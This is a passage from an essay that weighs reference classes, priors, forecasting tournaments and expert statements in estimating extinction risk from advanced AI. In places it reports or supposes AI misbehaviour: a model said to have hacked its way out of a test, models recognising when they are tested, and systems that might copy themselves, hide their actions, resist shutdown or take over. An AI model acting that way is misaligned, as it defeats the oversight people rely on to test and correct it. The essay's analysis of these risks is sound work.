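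The objections to the other four warnings left much less room for a disaster, because they addressed the process that was supposed to cause it. For example, if air loses energy faster than fusion can supply it, the reaction cannot spread. The argument about strangelets had gaps, but it too addressed the process.

This question sorts all seven cases correctly. Someone picking three of the seven at random as the correct warnings would get them all right only one time in 35. But that figure makes the method look better than it is, because whoever sorted the cases already knew the outcomes, and it is easy to find a flaw in an objection after the harm has happened.

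People found some of these gaps in time, which suggests the pattern isn't only hindsight. In the 1920s Henderson pointed out that lead builds up slowly, in 1934 Landau pointed out the possibility of a neutron reaction, and Dar and colleagues pointed out the gap in the argument from the Moon while the collider's safety was still under discussion. A better test would be to take objections to many old warnings, remove names and dates, and ask specialists who don't know the outcomes whether each objection, if true, would rule out the danger.

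The same question applies to the reasons people give for *believing* a warning. Even if everything Baldwin said about the size of the sky was true, radar could still find the bombers.

The swine flu campaign of 1976 had the same weakness, even though the warning came from scientists and the experts were unanimous. Hansen and Tickner explain that the outbreak fitted popular theories about timing, including one that major flu epidemics came every eleven years and another that dangerous strains returned after sixty or seventy. Even if both theories were right, the new virus could still have been mild. A British team tested this by giving the virus to six volunteers. Four developed minor symptoms and two had none. The team concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely. The scientists running the American programme knew about this result and went ahead. Hansen and Tickner think the decision was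 defensible given what was at stake, and six volunteers are not many. But the experiment examined the virus itself, and it gave a better forecast than the theories about timing.

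## Choosing a reference class for extreme AI risk

The 1976 swine flu looked dangerous when officials compared it with past epidemics, but mild when researchers tested it on volunteers. Estimates of the risk from advanced AI also depend on how we assess it, and the choice is harder. We can group advanced AI with failed prophecies, dangerous inventions, or the arrival of humans among less capable animals. The estimated chance of extinction ranges from well under one in a thousand to about two in three, depending on the group.

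### The reference class problem

*The Logic of Chance*, by the logician John Venn, first published in 1866, gives an example with invented figures. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis. Both statistics can be true, and neither settles whether he should go. Every person or event has countless properties, and so belongs to countless classes with different frequencies.

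In the twentieth century, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For John Smith, that would be English people with tuberculosis who moved to Madeira, provided there were enough of them. A narrower class resembles the case more closely but contains fewer examples. For AI that surpasses people at nearly everything, the narrowest class is empty, so we have to widen it, and we can do that in many ways.

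Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem affects every account of probability, including those that treat probabilities as degrees of belief. If he is right, "the probability that AI kills everyone" is incomplete until we say what information the probability takes into account.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can keep the reference class problem small for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million customers, for example, can find out which ways of grouping them lead to bad forecasts. The first development of superhuman AI is an individual case, so on this argument statistical tools cannot settle which reference class to use for it.

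*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) compares priors from several reference classes for human extinction by 2070 from artificial general intelligence (AGI) that exceeds human abilities. The priors range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and offers the numbers as a starting point. Most of them cover the first fifty years after superhuman AI arrives, so they apply to 2070 only if it arrives early in the period before then.

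### The parade of failed apocalypses

Sceptics most often place extreme AI risk in the class of predicted apocalypses. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, calls AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. In 1964, for example, the *New Republic* announced an age of famine, but obesity became widespread instead.

Palladium makes a better version of the argument. Since the First World War, people in the West have nearly always expected some technology to destroy civilisation, but have kept changing their minds about which one. Fear of nuclear explosions gave way to fear of fallout and then of nuclear winter, and fear of pollution gave way to fear of global warming. If people keep the conclusion when the reason for it fails, the reason was probably not what convinced them.

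The essay also describes how such fears spread. Careful thinkers argue, often correctly, that some process would end civilisation if it went far enough. For instance, enough radioactive cobalt spread evenly over the Earth would kill everyone outside a shelter. Other people then claim, on much weaker grounds, that the catastrophe will happen soon, and the public forgets the qualifications. After twenty or thirty years people lose interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument.

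Experts have made the same mistake. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, Mueller (2026) quotes the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who wrote in 1979 that the world was moving towards a nuclear war and added, "I do not believe that anything can be done to prevent it." The diplomat Joseph Grew thought a war with the Soviet Union was as certain as anything in the world. Mueller also cites Baldwin's forecast about the next war.

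This is a good reason to give little weight to a fear's popularity or an expert's tone of certainty. It is a weaker reason to think that the probability is tiny. Palladium describes about eight fears that became popular before AI: modern weapons after 1918, nuclear explosions, fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming. If each independently had a 50% chance of coming true, the chance that none would is 0.4%. If each had a 10% chance, it is 43%. A record of eight failures is therefore strong evidence that such warnings are not usually right, but very weak evidence about whether one in ten of them is.

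Only four of the eight fears have been tested, because three were about the effects of a nuclear war, which has not happened, and the warming is still under way. If four warnings each had a 10% chance of coming true, none would come true 66% of the time.

Mueller complains that today's alarmists are more careful than Morgenthau. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade can say afterwards, if we are still here, that they were "90 percent right". This is a real difficulty, because survival is 0.9 times as likely if the risk is 10% as it is if the risk is zero, so a quiet decade would barely count against the forecast. But the same is true of any forecast of an unlikely event, including a correct one, so the remedy is to examine the reasons for the 10% now.

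Mueller also thinks that people helped to prevent some of these disasters. He cites the peaceful end of the Cold War and approves of a *New York Times* editorial arguing that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If restraint helped us survive nuclear weapons, their place on the list is an argument for restraint, and we cannot also count them as a danger that was never real.

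### Trains and electricity

People often extend the list of false alarms much further back. The investor Sarah Guo, for example, has said that everything from trains to electricity was once considered the end of the world. If that were true, the class of false alarms would include nearly every major invention, and a new warning would deserve very little attention.

There is no sign that informed people seriously argued that trains or electricity would kill everyone. Victorians had exaggerated fears about trains, but these were about passengers. Doctors wrote in medical journals that the speed and jolting might drive passengers mad, and some railways had rules that put "insane persons" in a separate carriage. Fears about electricity were about linemen and households. In the 1880s New Yorkers demanded that companies bury their overhead electric wires after several people had died, and Thomas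 Edison, who sold direct current, campaigned to convince the public that his rivals' alternating current was deadly.

Palladium, which is unsympathetic to AI alarm, agrees that the age of trains and electric light had no such panic. Its closest example is the "coal question", the worry that industry would collapse when coal ran out, which interested intellectuals but made almost no impression on the public.

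Predictions that a technology will cause catastrophe therefore go back only about a century, and most technologies never prompted one. This rules out the easy argument that people always make such predictions about new inventions. Palladium's main argument still stands, because a habit that began in 1918 can still mislead us now.

### Inventions that looked dangerous

Instead of counting warnings, we can count inventions that someone might reasonably have feared would cause extinction. None of them has, but a frequency of zero is a poor estimate of risk when there are few cases. A driver who has had no accidents in their first week should not conclude that accidents are impossible.

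Freitas-Groff handles this with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, also known as the Jeffreys prior. It is a curve that shows how plausible each possible extinction rate is before we look at any cases. The curve is highest near 0% and 100%, and its average is 50%. In effect, we start as if we had already seen half an extinction and half a survival. After *n* inventions, of which *k* caused extinction, the estimate is:

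**(0.5 + k) / (1 + n)**

Since *k* is zero, the formula becomes 0.5/(n + 1). From a timeline of historic inventions, Freitas-Groff picked those for which it seemed possible to tell a story about extinction. The published estimate for a fifty-year period is 0.61%, which corresponds to 81 inventions, since 0.5/82 is 0.61%. Grouping similar inventions gives 5.0%, which corresponds to nine categories.

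A third estimate takes the share of today's emerging technologies that people plausibly claim could cause extinction and applies it to past inventions. About seven of them would have looked equally threatening, which gives an estimate of 6.3%. Estimates from the same history therefore differ by a factor of ten, depending only on what counts as one invention.

The choice of prior matters at least as much. A Beta(1, 1) prior treats every extinction rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. A Beta(0.1, 9.9) prior has a mean of 1% and might suit someone who thinks extinction is very hard to cause.

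| Prior | Average before any cases | 7 inventions | 9 categories | 81 inventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 11% | 9.1% | 1.2% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 0.6% |
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 1% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The highest figure is about a hundred times the lowest, although every cell uses the same fact, that no invention has caused extinction. With only seven or nine cases, the result mostly reflects our starting assumptions.

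Freitas-Groff also calculates how high the rate could be before our survival became very surprising. If 40% of threatening categories led to extinction, we would have a 1% chance of surviving all nine. For 81 separate inventions, the corresponding rate is 5.5%. The record therefore rules out very high rates, but we cannot use it to distinguish a rate of 1% from one in a million.

This class has the advantage that AI obviously belongs to it, but starting at 50% ignores everything else we know, such as how hard it is to kill every human being. Freitas-Groff accepts this objection and suggests treating the result as something like an upper bound.

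### Known extinction risks

People also argue that asteroids, exploding stars and engineered diseases could kill everyone, and scientists have estimated how likely some of these are. Freitas-Groff collected estimates with some basis in data and left out those that only reported an expert's opinion. The collected estimates of the risk over fifty years range from practically zero to 0.056%, or about 1 in 1,800. The highest is for biological terrorism. Researchers calculated it by looking at how quickly attacks become rarer as the number of deaths rises, then extending the curve to eight billion deaths.

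One reason to use this class is that it accounts for how hard it is to cause human extinction. A disease could kill most people and still leave survivors on islands, in submarines or in remote villages. Freitas-Groff also suspects that an educated reader who knew nothing about the debate would find the written case for extinction by AI about as convincing as the case for extinction by asteroid or supervolcano.

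Estimates based on asteroid impacts are probably too low for AI, because a system that pursued a goal and treated people as an obstacle might look for survivors, which an asteroid does not do. They could also be too high, because nobody has measured the danger from AI the way astronomers have counted asteroids. This reference class is most useful for checking the last step of an argument. Someone who claims that AI will cause extinction, rather than a lesser catastrophe, should be able to explain why nobody would survive.

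### Arrivals of a more capable species

People worried about AI often compare humanity's future with that of gorillas, whose survival now depends more on us than on them. Extinction rates in this reference class are much higher. About half of the species of megafauna (the largest land animals) and about two thirds of the genera (groups of related species) died out in the millennia after humans reached their part of the world.

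However, these figures all come from one capable species. Freitas-Groff points out that chimpanzees and other apes are also unusually intelligent and have not, as far as anyone knows, driven other animals to extinction. Averaging over the eight living species of great ape, including humans, lowers the figure from 50% to 6.25%, and averaging over about 450 species of primate lowers it to 0.11%. Freitas-Groff also quotes Joe Carlsmith's related point that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice.

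The result also depends on which animals are counted as victims. Large animals suffered far more than small ones, and on current trends about 16% of mammal species will be extinct within a century. Steinhardt adds in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* that losses were lightest in Africa, where other animals had evolved alongside humans and had time to develop defences.

Steinhardt also explains that most predators do not wipe out their prey because they starve when the prey become rare, which lets the prey recover. Humans could eat many other things, so they could go on hunting a species until none were left. Whether a similar limit would apply to AI depends on whether it would still need us. Today's systems depend on people to make their chips and run their power stations, so wiping us out would end them too. That protection would disappear if machines could do this work themselves.

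Freitas-Groff gives this class the most weight, because arguments about the dangers of intelligence should apply to intelligent animals if they apply to machines. The obvious objection is that we can choose how to train an AI system, test it and decide whether to release it, while mammoths had no such control over humans. Whether that control is enough depends on how well those methods work, which we can't learn from fossils.

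The comparison with species that humans displaced supports a loss of control more strongly than extinction. Humans use about half of the world's land, yet most of those species still exist. When Freitas-Groff adds other comparisons, such as the share of wealth that governments and companies control, the average estimate is that AI would control 16% to 26% of the resources now available to people. This is an expected share, not the probability of a takeover. AI might also control resources on our behalf, as a thermostat controls a boiler.

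### Events that killed one person in a hundred

Steinhardt combined lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and found 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade. That is about one every 45 years, or a 2% chance each year. Events that killed at least 10% were about a tenth as frequent, with a 0.2% chance each year. Over fifty years, these rates give a 64% chance of a disaster that kills at least 1% of the population and a 10% chance of one that kills at least 10%.

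The counts are uncertain because older records are incomplete and the world has been unusually calm since about 1960. Still, this is the only class that contains real disasters on the right scale. It also shows that "nothing like that ever happens" is false if "that" means the death of hundreds of millions of people. One per cent of today's population is about 80 million, and 10% is about 800 million.

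This reference class is much less useful for estimating the risk of extinction. In Steinhardt's data, events with ten times the death toll are about ten times rarer. If that pattern extended to 100% of the population, the chance of extinction would be 1 in 5,000 per year, and a human species would typically last about 5,000 years, but *Homo erectus* lasted more than a million. The pattern must therefore fail at some death toll, probably because epidemics and wars tend to die out as fewer potential victims remain.

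The class also pools catastrophes from all causes. All the events that killed 1% of humanity within a decade were wars, famines or epidemics, and Steinhardt notes that none came directly from a new technology. He concludes that a technology's newness alone cannot raise its risk far above the base rate. We should instead look for technologies that share the features of wars, famines and epidemics.

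The features he identifies are a very large scale from the start, the ability to reproduce and adapt, and the ability to coordinate as a group to gain land or power. He thinks AI has an unfortunate number of these, since a program can copy itself, learn from new data and work with its copies. If AI caused huge disasters as often as war, famine or epidemics have on average, it would have about a 3% chance of killing a tenth of humanity in fifty years. That assumption could easily be wrong in either direction, but it is a claim about what AI can do, and we can investigate it.

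### Reference class tennis

A forecast takes the outside view if it is based on the outcomes of similar past cases, and the inside view if it is based on the details of the case itself. The outside view often works better. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it. When asked about earlier essays, they said they usually finished one day before the deadline. That answer would have been a better forecast than the one they based on their plans.

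Yudkowsky accepts this result but objects to what people infer from it. A commenter had dismissed the idea of self-improving AI, arguing that beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, had a 0% success rate. The economist Robin Hanson instead compared self-improving AI with earlier jumps in growth. The human population doubled every 230,000 years among hunters and every 860 years among farmers, and the industrial economy now doubles in about 15 years. Hanson inferred that the next economy might double every week or two.

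Yudkowsky replied that, if pressed, he would choose the origin of life and the origin of human design as his reference class, and conclude that people who expect things to go on as before will look foolish. He called this exchange "reference class tennis". Each side can answer the other's reference class with a new one, and afterwards the winner will say that the correct comparison was obvious.

He thinks the outside view works for student essays because there are many of them, the next essay is about as similar to past ones as they are to each other, and roughly the same causes are at work each time. The inventions of farming and self-improving AI don't meet these conditions. He argues that saying "outside view" in such a case gives a debatable analogy the authority of a well-tested method and discourages people from looking at the details.

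Hanson answered that he had never tried to end the discussion. He argued that the inside view also relies on abstractions, such as "intelligence" and "self-improvement", and that we should ask how well those have worked in the past. This is a fair demand, because a long causal story can feel more solid than an analogy and still have a worse record.

Freitas-Groff's practical answer to Yudkowsky is to start the discussion with reference classes. Listing several shows what a person has to believe to reach a high or low estimate.

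| Reference class | Estimate | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted apocalypses | 5.6% | collapse or extinction, using eight failed warnings and a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior |
| Threatening inventions | 0.6% to 6.3% | extinction within 50 years |
| Known extinction risks | 0% to 0.06% | extinction within 50 years |
| More capable species | 0% to 67% | share of other species or genera that die out |
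| Mass-death events | 10% | death of at least a tenth of humanity within 50 years, from any cause |

The rows do not all measure the same thing, so we cannot simply average them. Even when they do, the result depends heavily on how we average. Suppose one class gives 10%, another gives 0.001%, and both seem equally good. Their arithmetic mean is about 5%, but their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 0.1%. Freitas-Groff's overall average for extinction is about 4% using the arithmetic mean and 0.03% using the geometric mean.

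If we think that one of the classes is the right guide but don't know which, the ordinary average is correct, for the same reason that we added the two terms in the formula for argument error. Someone who gives a 10% chance to a class that yields 17% must estimate the risk as at least 1.7%, whatever the other classes yield. An estimate below one in a thousand requires being almost sure that all the higher classes are bad guides, and a person needs an argument for that, not just a favourite class.

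The same rule could make any silly comparison important, so a reference class should count only to the extent that the causes of its outcomes would also operate in the case of AI. Freitas-Groff includes product defects, and 58.5% of car models are subject to a recall within fifty years. That rate is poor evidence about the chance that AI will kill everyone, because hardly any of the faults behind those recalls resemble the danger from AI. The reasons why some species displaced others deserve more weight than the dates of failed prophecies, which deserve little.

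### Disasters that leave no survivors

Every reference class that counts human extinctions has a total of zero because of an observation selection effect: people can only observe a history in which humans have survived. In 2010, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named a wider version of this problem the "anthropic shadow". They argued that survivors will underestimate the frequency of any kind of disaster that usually leaves no observers.

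Suppose a kind of disaster has a 50% chance of striking a planet like ours in a million years, and intelligent life, or its ancestors, has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 such planets, the disaster misses about 500, and life survives on about 50 of the rest. Observers later appear on these 550 planets and look for traces of the disaster, but only 50, or 9%, find any. If they take 9% as the true rate, they will greatly underestimate the actual 50% risk.

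The objection is that survival is itself evidence. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. He could never have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that they missed on purpose. In the same way, life survives on more planets if disasters are rare. If the true rate were 9%, 910 of the 1,000 planets would have observers and no traces of disaster, compared with 500 if the rate were 50%. We are therefore 0.55 times as likely (500/910) to find ourselves on such a planet under the higher rate as under the lower one. We would get the same ratio if we ignored the anthropic shadow.

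Someone who believes in the anthropic shadow would compare only planets that have observers. A clean record then has a probability of 91% at the higher rate and 99% at the lower one, so the ratio is 0.92 and the record is almost no evidence. Philosophers still disagree about which comparison is right. For threatening inventions, the Beta calculation holds only if our survival counts as evidence. Otherwise, 81 inventions without an extinction are no evidence about the risk, and the estimate stays at its initial 50%. Leslie's prisoner seems to be reasoning well, which favours counting our survival as evidence. But a conclusion that depends so heavily on this dispute should not carry much weight by itself.

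In 2005, Max Tegmark and Bostrom found a way round survivorship bias for some cosmic dangers. Our survival doesn't determine when our planet formed. If something often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, because few later ones would have had time to produce observers before being destroyed. The Earth formed fairly late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang. From this they calculated that such a catastrophe strikes a planet less than about once in a billion years. Since cosmic rays produce collisions similar to those in particle colliders, they could use this result to set a reassuringly low limit on the risk from colliders. The method doesn't help with AI, because no natural process has been creating a similar risk.

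Smaller disasters avoid the problem almost entirely. If life on the planets in the example had a 99% chance of surviving the disaster, 495 of the 995 planets with observers would have traces of it, or 49.7%, which is very close to the true 50%. The Black Death killed a large share of humanity but left many people to record it, so selection hardly affects Steinhardt's count of wars, famines and epidemics. We can also see the extinctions of other species, including other kinds of human, so the long life of *Homo erectus* is better evidence about natural dangers than our own survival is.

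A small disaster is evidence about a large one only if the same process can produce both. Freitas-Groff tried to extrapolate by fitting curves to the few deaths linked to AI systems so far. Some curves put the yearly chance of eight billion deaths at zero, another put it at 1 in 10,000, and none passed a goodness-of-fit test. Most of the deaths so far have little in common with those a power-seeking machine would cause, so even a curve that fit well would have been weak evidence about that risk.

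Some dangers also have no small version. A lump of uranium slightly too small to sustain a chain reaction does not cause a small explosion. In 1939 the useful evidence was the number of neutrons each fission released, which physicists could measure long before anyone had enough uranium for a bomb. If AI has a threshold of this kind, we will learn little from accident statistics before AI crosses it. Researchers can still test whether systems copy themselves without permission, hide what they are doing or resist being switched off, and whether they do so more often as they become more capable.

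## Whose disbelief counts: forecasters, AI researchers and critics

Few people can run such tests on AI systems or judge the results, so most of us rely partly on the opinions of better-informed people, who disagree. Some who build AI believe it could kill everyone, while some well-informed critics call the idea absurd. Their opinions deserve more weight if they know a lot about the disputed question, and less if they would have said the same thing anyway.

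### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were subject experts and superforecasters, people picked for their unusually accurate record on short-range questions. They made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, they worked in four stages, discussed their forecasts in teams and could win prizes for explaining their reasons well.

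Nobody can wait until 2100 to reward an accurate forecast, so the institute used a method called reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and the closest earned the highest scores. These were the median forecasts for AI:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
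| AI kills over 10% of people within five years: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI causes extinction: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

In the tournament, extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. The AI experts thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did.

Both groups thought the claim plausible enough to need checking. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at about five times the risk from nuclear weapons, although they thought nuclear weapons were more likely to kill a tenth of humanity. When the institute asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the different risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

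Many of the doubts were about whether AI could kill everyone. Participants argued that the logistics would be extremely hard, that people would defend themselves, and that an AI would gain little by hunting down the millions in remote places. Others replied that it might use engineered diseases and would need to succeed only once. Some argued that society may spend too little on preventing the danger because it sounds strange.

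Participants with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of the risk. The top fifth of the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for the experts as a whole. This is weak evidence that better forecasters are less worried, because the top fifth was only five people and the score measures how well someone predicts other people's opinions. The superforecasters did better than the experts on this score because they were better at predicting one another. Hadshar points out that they are a fairly small social group who have discussed forecasts together a lot. They may therefore share mistakes as well as knowledge.

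### How the forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the results, including these four about AI:

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
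| Score reached on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. A likelihood ratio of around 4 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress is easier to defend than the ratio of about 65 we would get by multiplying the ratios for all four results. Multiplying them assumes the results were independent, but all four depend heavily on how fast the same kind of system improved, so it would count one surprise several times.

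The experts may also have done well on AI partly because experts generally expect fast progress in their own fields. Climate experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The machines removed 0.01 million. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and that both did much better than educated members of the public.

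None of this directly shows who is right about extinction. The institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people were on the short-range questions and how large they thought the long-term risks were. Someone can be good at predicting test scores and bad at predicting what a powerful machine would do, or the reverse.

We can, however, estimate how much the superforecasters' mistake about AI progress should change their view of the risk. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour, or had transformed the world just as profoundly. Under that assumption, the median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts. So even a typical superforecaster who became certain that such AI was coming would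 put the risk at a sixth of the experts' 6%. Most of the disagreement was about what happens after powerful AI arrives, which test scores cannot settle.

### The 2026 survey

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the survey conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026, which covered catastrophes under different assumptions about AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

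The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 if progress was slow, and a 10% chance if it was rapid. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of people within five years, so these are not estimates of extinction. In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15%.

The closest figure from 2022 is the AI experts' 12%, which was not conditional on rapid progress. It is slightly higher than the 2026 figure for the rapid scenario, even though AI had improved faster than the 2022 experts expected. The two surveys used different panels, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that experts have become calmer. Anyone who quotes "the expert estimate" should say which experts gave it and what they assumed.

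Participants broadly agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. Superforecasters who doubt that AI will cause extinction still think it could do serious harm. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave 62%, and the public's figure was 35%.

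### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate

The question reached a much larger audience on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon thought the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure to compete, but did not call it fake. Coxon said researchers saw the danger and carried on because they believed a rival would move faster if they stopped.

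Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He wrote of the possibility that AI kills all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to find one. According to TechSpot (2026), he also said that the risk from current models was low and that he worried about AI systems that improve themselves.

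Coxon's statement covers the period up to around 2030 and Hubinger's the period up to around 2036, but Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opened by saying that the researchers had warned of destruction "this decade". Someone could think extinction by 2030 nearly impossible and still agree with Hubinger.

Other researchers supported them. Samuel Marks, who also works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and become safe, but he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

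### Marcus's reply

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has criticised the AI industry for years. In his first reaction, *Two dire warnings* (2026), he disagreed with Coxon about timing but found Coxon's account of how people think inside the companies plausible. A day later, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he wrote of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies". The two judgments are compatible because the first was about what AI researchers believe and the second about whether those beliefs are true.

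Marcus's main objection is that nobody has properly explained how superintelligent machines that wanted to take over would cause the death of every human being. He thinks the best attempt is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, but he finds its explanation of this step weak. He also thinks that people who predict extinction know very little about war and underestimate humanity's ability to fight back.

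As with the historical warnings, it helps to ask whether the danger could still be real if everything the critic says is true. A catastrophe could, because humanity could win a war against machines and still lose a tenth of its people. Marcus's objection is stronger against extinction. People have tried for years to describe a convincing route to extinction, and their difficulty is some evidence that it is hard to bring about. That is a good reason to consider extinction much less likely than catastrophe, as both groups in the 2022 tournament did.

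The lack of a detailed scenario is not a reason to put the probability of extinction close to zero. A beginner at chess cannot predict a grandmaster's winning moves but can still be sure of losing. The comparison has a limit, since a grandmaster who starts with only a king cannot win. What a superintelligent machine could do would depend partly on what it had at the start, such as factories, laboratories, weapons or people willing to help it. Marcus is right that those who predict extinction should say more about this.

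Marcus also argues that talk of doom has attracted billions in investment and made the leading AI companies more powerful. He may be right, and that would matter when deciding how to campaign. But it would not show that the warning is false, because a true warning could have the same effects.

### Ball's reply

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball accepts that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere but objects that journalists treated them as authorities without asking how they knew. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause extinction, he pointed to a recent incident in which an OpenAI model had hacked its way out of a test. Ball replies that he could have made up that story with no inside knowledge. He says Hubinger's 10% figure seems "plucked out of thin air".

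Ball is largely right about the number. Hubinger's post gave no calculation, and we can learn little from the figure except that a well-placed researcher is very worried. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, puts the risk at 10% to 20% but agrees that such figures are guesses. "They're just giving you their gut feeling," he told CNN, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* explains that people inside an AI company can use a figure of 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented.

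But a poorly supported 10% is no evidence for a figure near zero, which would need support of its own. The AI researcher Yann LeCun says that any estimate is a wild guess, then adds that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which is also an estimate, though a vaguer one. In a second essay, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the real problem is how the debate is framed, not the numbers. He thinks the industry has spent years encouraging people to see its founders as geniuses whose creations nobody else can understand. This helps explain why interviewers were so easily stunned, but it is not evidence of how dangerous the technology is.

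Ball writes in the introduction to his first article that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong. The tournament's AI questions are a poor example for his purpose, because the experts erred by predicting too little progress. Ball has a better example in the forecast by Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade. Ball says this forecast astonishes people who develop drugs.

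That example supports a point Marcus also makes, that people who build AI models know a lot about what models can do, but not necessarily about medicine or war. Whether a hostile AI could kill everyone is a question for epidemiologists and military planners as much as for programmers. Whether or not AI researchers think there is a danger, their opinions deserve much more weight on the early steps of the argument than on the last one.

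Finally, Ball worries that talk of extinction distracts people from fraud, deepfakes and other harms that AI already causes. Again, this could be true whether or not the larger danger is real.

### Money and inside knowledge

Critics have accused AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products seem powerful, raise their valuations and win regulations that would keep out competitors. The timing of the posts encouraged this suspicion, because Anthropic was weeks away from a public share offering that could value it at $2 trillion.

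Coxon's finances don't fit the theory well. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of his shares. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he was not completely disinterested, but giving up his Anthropic shares is strong evidence that he meant what he said. Hubinger kept his job, but he said publicly that his employer has no plan for controlling its future products, which is unlikely to reassure investors.

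Employees also have a reason to play down the danger, since their salaries depend on the work continuing. Coxon said executives and senior researchers sounded calmer in the press than in private. Financial interests can therefore lead insiders to play the danger up or down, and it is hard to say which effect is stronger.

Marcus and Ball both accept that the researchers believe what they say, so their arguments depend little on the accusation of marketing. Laplace's witness could give a false report by mistake or by lying. Coxon's sacrifice makes it much less likely that he was lying, but it is little evidence of whether he was mistaken.

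Inside knowledge could make a mistake less likely. Axios' reporters argue that it would be reckless to ignore people who see models before the public does. Some of what Coxon reported comes from daily experience, such as his remark to Axios that models now routinely recognise when someone is testing them. But nobody at these companies has seen a superintelligence, let alone one trying to take over the world, so on that part of the argument they are reasoning from theory, as outsiders do.

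### People who share an outlook

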